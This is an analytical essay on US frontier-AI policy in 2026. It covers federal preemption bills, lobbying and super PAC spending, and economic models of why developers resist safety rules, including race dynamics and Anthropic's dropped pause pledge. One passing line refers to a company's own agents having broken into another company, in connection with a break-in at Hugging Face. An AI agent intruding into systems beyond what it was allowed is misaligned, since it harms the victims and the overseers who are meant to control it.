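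Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on watermarking AI content. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the safety laws would survive, but Trahan is a sponsor, so her office's account is probably the better guide to what the sponsors intended.

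According to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, two technology trade groups supported the draft, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. Critics included the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, and the co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI, who said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

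In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court. This is plausible because a rule about deployment can also affect development. For example, if a state forbids chatbots from encouraging self-harm, the rule concerns deployed products, but a company may have to retrain its model to comply. It could then argue that the state is regulating development. Even if the company lost, the state would have spent years and public money on the case.

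The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the House committee responsible for its subject. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### The FRONTIER Act and its redraft

The safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development. Its preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

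The federal duties would in some ways be stricter than the state ones for the largest companies, so a company that preferred the federal bill would not simply be choosing weaker rules. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would have to hire a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under SB 315, an auditor mainly checks whether the company follows its own framework. The maximum federal penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, whereas Illinois can fine a repeat offender at most $3 million for a violation.

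Still, the ceiling would have had drawbacks. The Commerce Department would get 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing rules for verifiers. If preemption took effect on signing, the states would lose their powers at least several months before those federal requirements existed, and the gap would be longer if the department missed its deadline. The department could also raise the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers, but the summary includes no power to lower them. If a smaller developer built a dangerous model cheaply, the states could not fill the gap and Congress would have to act.

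On 19 November 2026, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a new outline that changes the clause to floor preemption, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Politico reported that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective, which may be unclear when a law demands faster incident reports but exempts more companies.

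The companies have asked for a single rulebook, which a federal floor would not give them because states could still add stricter rules. A company could therefore oppose a floor and still sincerely want uniform rules. Support for a strict federal ceiling would be better evidence of sincerity, because the company would gain uniformity but no leniency. If a company backs ceilings only when the federal rules are weak, its concern about the patchwork of state laws is probably secondary.

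### What the companies spend on federal lobbying

In their mandatory federal lobbying reports for July to September 2026, Anthropic disclosed spending $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier developers use, $2.15 million (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*). Each amount was the company's highest for any quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*), and its parent company, Alphabet, spent $4.13 million in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026).

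OpenAI spent $2.22 million on lobbying in the first half of the year and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). With the third quarter included, the nine-month totals were about $3.75 million for OpenAI and $5.64 million for Anthropic.

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, but the amounts in the companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, since Nvidia used a definition of lobbying from the tax code and the other two used the one in the lobbying law. The different definitions are a good reason not to compare Nvidia's figure closely with the others, but they don't obviously explain why a total drawn from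 the filings would exceed their sum by $1.7 million, so the lower number is safer to use.

Anthropic, which has supported state safety laws and asks for binding federal rules, has outspent OpenAI on lobbying all year. The filings therefore don't support the claim Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, made to Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. But Anthropic's total doesn't measure support for regulation either. Its third-quarter filing covers children's online safety, export controls on chips, the electricity costs of data centres and an executive order that renames AI "superintelligence". OpenAI's covers copyright, cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information with one another. As Exame pointed out, a filing lists subjects without showing whether the company supported or opposed each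 provision, and the amount spent doesn't show whether the lobbying worked.

The figures also leave out a lot of lobbying. Federal reports don't cover lobbying in Sacramento, Albany or Springfield, where state legislators have passed the binding rules on frontier safety. They also list a trade group's lobbying under the group's name, although its member companies pay for it. *Generative Influence*, a Public Citizen study (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), counted 3,570 people who disclosed work on AI issues in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce hired 91 of them, more than any other client. The Information Technology Industry Council, which later backed the Great American AI Act, had 45, as many as Google.

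These counts have weaknesses too. Most of the lobbyists also work on other subjects, and the study includes hospitals, retailers and weapons makers that may care little about frontier safety. But it searched for particular phrases, so it missed lobbyists who described their work in vaguer terms.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First, launched months later to counter it, wants stricter rules. The table draws on NDTV Profit, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) and Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

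| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores | About $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
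| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled in early November | 10 of 17 |

The money in the table came from individuals, although press reports often call these networks OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Brockman gave his own money, and he dropped a planned second gift of $25 million because many OpenAI employees objected strongly after the Bores race. Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI and many other technology companies, so they have their own reasons to want light regulation.

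Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it be spent on election work. Such a gift can still help a campaign indirectly if it covers costs that other donors would have paid. Amodei's $1 million is less than 2 per cent of what Public First says it spent.

The separation between a company and a campaign its president funds matters most for OpenAI, because the two have sought different policies. In September 2026 OpenAI asked California to toughen a state law it had once fought, while Leading the Future, with money from OpenAI's president, Brockman, was campaigning to override state laws, as Stan (2026) noted in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. The company and the campaign are legally separate, but a legislator who hears from OpenAI's lobbyists knows who its president is and may find it hard to treat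 the two as unrelated.

Both networks spent far less than Musk, who put more than $445 million into the election. He runs xAI, but he also has other companies and broad political interests, so counting this as AI money would be misleading.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for the two networks range from about $51 million to $117 million, mainly because they cover different spending. Sledge counted $50.7 million in the primaries alone, using federal election records. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, shows $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. The networks' own totals add up to about $117 million. Some of the spending missing from the tracker's figure went to other contests, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's race for governor. Running costs and advertising that supports no particular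 candidate may account for more of it.

A figure of $250 million also circulates, but it includes the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, put crypto's share at $170 million. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which agrees with her tracker.

Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments, but in early November it had just over $20 million left after spending at least $54 million. Brockman's cancelled gift accounts for part of the gap between the money pledged and the money paid.

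### The contest over Alex Bores

Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The two networks together spent more than $21 million on his race, over two-fifths of their total spending on the primaries. He finished second to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future could claim that it had defeated the author of a state AI law, which might deter other legislators from writing one. But money alone can't explain the result, because Public First spent nearly twice as much and lost. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the attack did not replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. The attack also mobilised AI safety advocates, and Leading the Future lost its second Brockman donation as a result of it. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

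### What the win rates are worth

Leading the Future's record of 41 wins out of 48 (85 per cent) does not by itself show strong influence over the new Congress. Most American congressional seats are safe for one party, so a group can raise its win rate by backing favourites. If it supported 40 candidates who each had a 98 per cent chance of winning and eight in even contests, it should expect about 43 wins even if its money had no effect.

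Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent, but most of its wins came in races its candidates were expected to win. According to White's figures, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Similarly, Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

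Spending on safe seats may still make sense if the aim is access to people who will certainly be in Congress. A member who received help might take a donor's call or agree to delay a bill. But some of Leading the Future's beneficiaries have already taken positions it dislikes. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the largest recipients, called for federal guardrails, and Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, endorsed state AI regulation.

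Public First's record of 10 wins out of 17, or 59 per cent, needs the same treatment. The lower rate doesn't show that its money had less effect, since a group that picks hard races should expect to lose more of them. The ten wins don't show that the money worked either, because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats and some of its candidates would have won without help. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won, but his victory is weak evidence of Public First's influence unless he was at risk of losing. The money is more likely to have mattered for Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who only narrowly won her primary, but confirming that would require knowing how she would have done without it. Public First's largest known spending was on Bores, who received about a quarter of its reported total and lost.

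### Voters and the next Congress

The elections changed the prospects for preemption more than either network did. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidate. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

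These results make it riskier for a member of Congress to vote for removing state protections, but they don't show support for frontier safety laws in particular. The question about candidates combined AI with data centres, which people oppose for reasons such as their demand for electricity, and someone worried about jobs may have no view on whether a developer should hire an outside auditor.

Federal AI rules would be hard to pass. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and that Trump could veto whatever passes. Blocking a bill takes much less support than passing one, so opponents of regulation can lose many elections and still block federal bills. They would have a harder time in the states, where Democrats took full control of six more governments in November. Companies may therefore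 face more state bills in 2027, with less chance that a federal law will preempt them.

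## Commercial incentives: the cost of delay and the fear of falling behind

More state bills would cost frontier developers money even if every executive believed the warnings behind the bills. A company bears most of the cost of following a safety rule, but most of the harm the rule prevents would have fallen on other people. Competition raises the cost further, because a company that has to wait can lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. These two pressures lead to different predictions about which rules a company will fight, though commentators often treat them as one.

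### Private and social cost

The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $20 billion a year in testing, delay and lost sales. The rule cuts the annual chance that the developer's models cause a catastrophe with $10 trillion in damage from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The developer is worth $1 trillion and can't lose more than that, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest of the damage.

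| | Society, including the developer | The developer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $10 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected yearly loss without the rule | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected yearly loss with the rule | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Yearly gain in safety | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Yearly cost of the rule | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Net result | $30 billion gain | $15 billion loss |

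This holds even if everyone in the company believes the danger is real. A yearly chance of 1 per cent is not high by insiders' standards. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, which works out at a little over 1 per cent a year. If the developer in the illustration thought the chance was 2 per cent and the rule would halve it, the rule would still leave it a net $10 billion a year worse off. It would break even only if it thought the chance was 4 per cent, when society's expected loss would be $400 billion a year.

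The result depends on some of the assumptions. If the $20 billion were a one-off cost and the protection lasted, the developer would recover its money after four years (ignoring interest), so an owner with a long horizon might accept the rule. Some of the developer's cost may also be no loss to society, since a customer who moves to a competitor still gets served. But delaying a useful product also hurts its users, and the table doesn't include that harm.

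Although the cap on losses protects the company, its executives and their families would be in the same danger as everyone else in a catastrophe that killed people indiscriminately. This gives executives a non-financial reason for caution, which may partly explain how some of them talk about AI. But a purely self-interested executive would count only the danger to their own household and ignore the other eight billion people, so personal risk narrows the gap between the company's incentives and the public's interest without closing it.

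### Why the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

Lawyers call a party that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how such a party behaves. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

In Shavell's model, a firm chooses a level of care x, measured by its cost, and more care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does damage L. Society does best when the firm minimises x + p(x)L. But if the firm is indifferent to risk, is liable for every accident it causes, and has assets y smaller than L, it will minimise x + p(x)y. It therefore takes too little care, or none if its assets are small enough. It also engages too readily in the dangerous activity. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant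 capable of causing billions in losses. For an AI developer, the equivalent decision is whether to train a model at all.

The problem is milder under a standard of reasonable care. Suppose the precautions in the illustration would meet that standard, and the developer's whole loss would come through lawsuits. Spending $20 billion would then remove all $10 billion of its expected liability instead of half. That doubles the incentive, but the saving is still less than the cost. A developer worth more than $2 trillion would take the precautions willingly, while the threshold would be $4 trillion if developers were liable regardless of care. This is a point in favour of the "reasonable care" wording in the amended SB 1047, at least for very rich companies.

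A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that the buyer would never have borne. For the developer in the illustration, the share is nine-tenths. A law could make insurance compulsory, so that the developer paid in advance for the harm it was likely to cause. But this would improve its precautions only if insurers could observe them and adjust the premium. Otherwise, an insured firm may take less care than one that is risking its own assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, added that such requirements can keep out parties with few assets, which in AI would mean smaller developers. Insurers also probably couldn't pay a $10 trillion claim.

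Direct safety regulation avoids the problem that a firm may lack the assets to pay for the harm it causes, because the firm must take the required steps before it may operate. Shavell thought the value of such regulation depended on whether the authority could devise good rules, and Anthropic made much the same objection to SB 1047 in 2024. A firm that complies also doesn't pay for the risk that remains, so it may still do too much of the dangerous activity. Criminal penalties can deter people who would not be deterred by the loss of a company's assets, but Shavell noted that they are costly to impose.

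### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

In the illustration, the public gains more from the rule than the developer loses, but in such cases the public often fails to outspend the developer on lobbying. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *collective action* (Olson, 2008). The benefits of lobbying for a group go to every member, including those who paid nothing. If an industry has two large firms, each gets half of what its lobbying wins, which may well cover the cost, whereas each member of a group of a million gets one millionth and so has little reason to pay.

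The $50 billion safety gain is worth about $6 to each of the world's eight billion people, which is too little to justify hiring a lobbyist or checking whether a draft bill lets the auditor see unredacted documents. The developer has $15 billion a year at stake and can afford to do both. Frontier developers are also few enough to negotiate with one another and share the costs of a campaign, often through trade groups.

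The 2026 elections fit Olson's theory poorly. Public First reported outspending Leading the Future, and voters turned against the industry even though each stood to gain very little. The theory can explain the spending, since a few wealthy donors with strong views are themselves a small group, but it has more trouble explaining the voters. The imbalance between the industry and the public is probably greatest in the details of bills, which hardly anyone outside the industry follows, and smaller once AI becomes an election issue.

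### Investors, computing contracts and share sales

A frontier developer spends enormous sums before a model earns anything, and its investors and suppliers of computing power expect a return. OpenAI's directors saw how much influence these backers have in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of computing power, offered to hire Altman and his staff, and the directors reinstated him. Employees' loyalties and shares also influenced the decision, but a board that can't dismiss its chief executive would probably struggle to stop a profitable model.

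Computing contracts make delay expensive even when nothing goes wrong. If a developer has agreed to pay a hypothetical $40 billion a year for computing power, six weeks cost about $4.6 billion whether or not it is training a model. The developer can recover some of this by using the machines to serve customers or run smaller experiments, so a delay to one large training run, like Anthropic's six-week delay, costs less than a complete halt.

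A planned share sale also adds pressure, because buyers pay for expected growth. A company that sells 5 per cent of itself at a value of $1 trillion raises $50 billion. If a new law lowers that value by a tenth, the company raises $5 billion less. A company would therefore probably resist new rules most strongly in the months before a sale. Anthropic's behaviour only partly fits this pattern. It called for a coordinated slowdown just as it was filing for its listing, but it announced its own costly delay only after the shares had begun trading.

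Roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a record one-third of US wealth depends on those shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A slowdown that lowered share prices would immediately and visibly hurt many households, so politicians might hesitate to order one even if no company lobbied against it.

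Some investors should also be more cautious than the companies they own, because their holdings are spread widely. A pension fund with 1 per cent of the developer in the illustration bears $200 million of the rule's yearly cost and recovers only $50 million through those shares. But if the fund also owns 1 per cent of everything else that the catastrophe would destroy, its total gain from the added safety is $500 million, and it should favour the rule. Olson's problem applies here too, since a fund that campaigned for the rule would share the benefit with every other investor.

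### A game between two companies

So far the developer has had no competitors. Now suppose that companies A and B each decide whether to slow down for safety or race ahead. The scores below show how well each company does by its own judgement, with A's score first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant strategy. The same reasoning applies to B, so both companies race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing together. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still choose to race.

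Suppose the government imposes a 2-point penalty on any company that races. Racing alone then scores 2 instead of 4, and racing together scores −1 instead of 1. Slowing is now the better choice whatever the other company does, so both slow and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 point would have the same effect. Each company's score rises from 1 to 3, so a selfish company could reasonably lobby for a penalty on itself, provided its competitor faced the same one. If the penalty applied only to A, then A would slow, B would keep racing, and A's score would fall from 1 to 0.

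The dilemma also depends on how much a company gains by racing alone. Suppose it gains only 2, perhaps because competitors can copy any advance within weeks. If B slows, A now gets 3 by slowing and 2 by racing, so it does best by slowing too. If B races, A still does best by racing. The companies may both slow or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, a company should slow if it thinks its competitor is more likely than not to do the same. The problem is then one of trust, and inspections or shared records might solve it without any penalty.

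Company leaders mostly describe their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and employees who signed a petition for coordination cited "intense competitive pressure". Because this description excuses the people who give it, the companies' actions are better evidence. Altman said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and Anthropic delayed a flagship model by six weeks. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, neither company would have slowed down alone. Short delays may hurt a company less than the table implies, or the companies may have feared for their reputations.

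Repeated competition can make cooperation easier, since a company that races today can expect its competitor to retaliate with the next model. But if the first company to build AGI gains a permanent advantage, later rounds won't matter, and the threat of retaliation will weaken just when the danger is greatest. Competitors who privately agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law. OpenAI has recently lobbied for antitrust protection for companies that share information, which is at least consistent with wanting to escape the dilemma.

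### A race with more teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between n teams to build AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a competitor's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

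In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the competitor's AI would also have been safe with probability s. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case out of n in which it would have won anyway. It stops cutting safety when these two effects balance, at s = μ/(en). If that fraction exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety.

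With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one-half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, they choose complete safety. Competition is enough to produce the danger in this model, even though the teams' losses aren't capped and nobody outside the race suffers. By contrast, the developer in the earlier illustration would have resisted the rule even without a competitor.

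Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ and e at 1, their formulas give a disaster risk of one-half if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk rises to two-thirds if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows the other's. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes the most risk if its nearest competitor is close behind.

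This differs from the trust version of the two-company game, where information helps because a company that knows its competitor has really slowed down has less reason to race. Learning that a competitor is about to overtake it gives a company more reason to race. Laws that make developers publish test results may therefore have mixed effects, because the same report can show both how careful a developer is and how far ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues thought it more useful to reduce enmity, through trust, joint projects and agreements to leave the race. Their model assumes a single winner, whereas real developers have so far kept passing one another.

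### Rules that bind everyone

If the two-company game describes the industry well, each developer should welcome rules that bind all developers and resist rules that bind only itself. SB 1047 is a fair test because it would have applied to every large developer doing business in California, including all the main American competitors. A company couldn't have avoided it by moving its offices to Texas, which also weakens OpenAI's warning that the bill could drive engineers out of the state.

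OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, though Anthropic and Musk were more favourable. A similar pattern may have continued into 2026. According to Axios, Alex Bores said that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Bores is a critic of the industry whose opponents received money from OpenAI's president, so his word alone isn't conclusive. OpenAI had also endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois that May. But compulsory audits of every large developer are another rule that companies in a prisoner's dilemma should want.

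The companies may have thought the bill would delay them without making anyone safer, as Meta's complaint about standards that don't exist suggests. Or they may have feared competitors outside the law's reach, above all in China. A third possibility is that they were never in a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, each company gets 3 if both slow and 1 if both race. Suppose a company actually values slowing together at only 0.5, because the lost profit outweighs its small share of the added safety. It would then oppose the rule even if every competitor in the world had to obey it.

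This third explanation is another form of the $20 billion illustration and the simplest account of companies' opposition to regulation from 2023 to 2025. The dilemma fits OpenAI's September 2026 request for mandatory national rules much better. Both accounts can be right at different times, since a company's view of the payoffs can change after its own agents have broken into another company.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

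Anthropic's safety policy provides a cleaner test, because it bound only Anthropic. The first version, from September 2023, relied on if-then commitments that required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't introduce adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

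Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." An appendix, kept in the 2 April 2026 revision, sets out what Anthropic commits to do if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations.

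Anthropic acted much as a company in the two-company game would. It dropped a rule that bound only itself, offered to follow stricter standards if others did, and said that the best solution was for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

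Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition in its announcement. It said that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before it ended. Some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report stating that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

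These difficulties were real, but they didn't force Anthropic to drop the pledge. If a company has promised to stop when it can't make a model safe, and then finds that it can't, the promise requires it to stop. In the announcement, Anthropic admits that it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but says this would have undermined the policy's spirit. It doesn't discuss keeping the pause and accepting the commercial loss, presumably because the fear of falling behind made that option unattractive.

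The pledge's critics and defenders disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change, readers argued over whether anyone had promised to pause alone. One quoted an earlier explanation of such commitments, under which a developer would delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read this as making an exception when competitors don't delay. Anthropic's 2026 policy supports that reading, since it says the previous policy required safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

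Anthropic's claim that pausing alone would make the world less safe is harder to judge. It holds if competitors would keep the same speed whatever Anthropic did. But if OpenAI releases models faster because Anthropic does, a pause at Anthropic would also relieve some of the pressure on OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, described a race between these two companies in particular and said that neither was acting responsibly. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a responsible developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge in anticipation of that situation, before the pledge had set the company back. Nine months later it voluntarily delayed a flagship model, so it was willing to accept some of the disadvantages of going slower, at least when it could choose the length of the delay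 and end it at any time.

### The China argument

A national law can bind every American company and still leave out their foreign competitors, so from Washington's point of view it looks like a penalty on only one side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter.

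The companies made versions of this argument well before then. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) reviewed their March 2025 submissions to the White House. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and said state rules could hurt competitiveness and national security. Google wrote that policy would determine the outcome of a global competition, and asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance" and warned that energy shortages might push developers overseas. It also asked for more government capacity to test powerful models, so the same fear of China led companies to ask for quite different policies.

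Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying idea that a country can give up safety oversight to win the race and then write the rules from a position of strength. He argues that this depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that the lead will last, that regulation slows developers substantially, and that going faster without safeguards makes the country more secure overall.

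He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. An advantage that disappears that quickly is a weak reason to give up oversight. In the two-company game, this lowers the reward for racing alone, and if the reward falls far enough, the dilemma becomes a problem of trust. But a narrow gap also means that America could lose first place through a short delay. If AGI gives whoever builds it first a decisive advantage, a lead of a few weeks at the right moment might be enough to secure it, but not if capabilities spread quickly even then.

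Abiri's case that regulation does little to slow AI development rests partly on research into environmental rules, which has generally found that they have small effects on competitiveness and encourage some cleaner technology. He also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors. His case is persuasive for safety plans, incident reports and perhaps audits, which take up little of a developer's time. It is not persuasive for a pause, or for licensing that holds back a finished model for months, because those rules protect people by causing delay. The China argument is therefore weaker against the rules American states have passed than against the ones campaigners most want.

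The deepest disagreement is over the assumption about security. Abiri expects deregulation to leave America more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation in the near term, then to biological weapons made or used by small groups, and eventually to AGI that nobody can control. A catastrophe caused by uncontrollable AGI would harm America no matter which country's laboratory built it. A supporter of the race can answer that a Chinese government with the most powerful AI is also a serious danger, and that American restraint does nothing to make Chinese systems safer. That is a strong argument against rules that seriously slow American developers, but it isn't a reason to skip precautions that delay them by a few days.

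Abiri sees similar reasoning in Beijing, although he concedes that the evidence there is more circumstantial because officials deliberate in private. In July 2023 China dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, and scholars link this to a wish to help Chinese companies compete. But it kept mandatory algorithm filings, security assessments and strict content rules. Chinese developers thus face more official review than "the Chinese won't pause" suggests, though much of it concerns political speech and may do little to prevent catastrophes. If each government relaxes its rules because it expects the other to, everyone ends up racing, which is the outcome Abiri's title refers to.

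Amodei told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. His company's June 2026 call for a slowdown coordinated across countries is compatible with that, since it would include China. OpenAI's change is harder to reconcile with what it said in 2025. Chinese open-weight models were catching up by the summer of 2026, so a company that opposed regulation mainly out of fear of China should have opposed it more firmly than before. OpenAI instead asked for binding rules, without making them conditional on China doing the same.

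## The case for regulating later

Someone with no money in an AI company can expect the technology to become dangerous and still want lawmakers to wait. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, holds roughly this view. In September 2025, after he had moved to a think tank, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that superintelligence was at least 80 per cent likely within 20 years. He doubted that an AI system would turn on humanity by itself, but he took misuse seriously and mocked the idea that suing a terrorist after an attack was an adequate remedy. He still opposed most proposed rules because he thought nobody yet understood the technology well enough to write them.

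### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects on society. By the time they can see those effects, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the early ignorance is hard to avoid because a young technology keeps changing form and its effects appear only once people use it widely. Ball gave the example of the iPhone in 2007, when it was easy to predict that everyone would soon carry a web browser but much harder to predict Uber.

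Chesterman (2023) wrote that the question for emerging technologies is when to regulate, not whether. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes this timing dilemma worse because it develops quickly and its workings are opaque. Rapid development shortens the period in which AI is easy to steer, and opacity means that people learn less during that period.

The dilemma supports early rules as much as late ones, since a government that waits to learn more may lose control of the technology. Ball's case for waiting depends on the further claim that laws also become entrenched. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said, meaning that early choices narrow later ones. In his example, if lawmakers restrict open models now for fear of abuse, and the worse danger turns out to be a few companies with enormous power, the law will have strengthened those companies. Ball admitted that open models might prove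 to be a terrible idea.

Ball made a similar point about models that keep learning after release. A developer might achieve this by giving a model a very long working memory, which would change little for regulators. But if the model could rewrite its own weights as it worked, the results of a safety test from the previous month might no longer apply. He didn't want a law that assumed either design.

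### What waiting is worth

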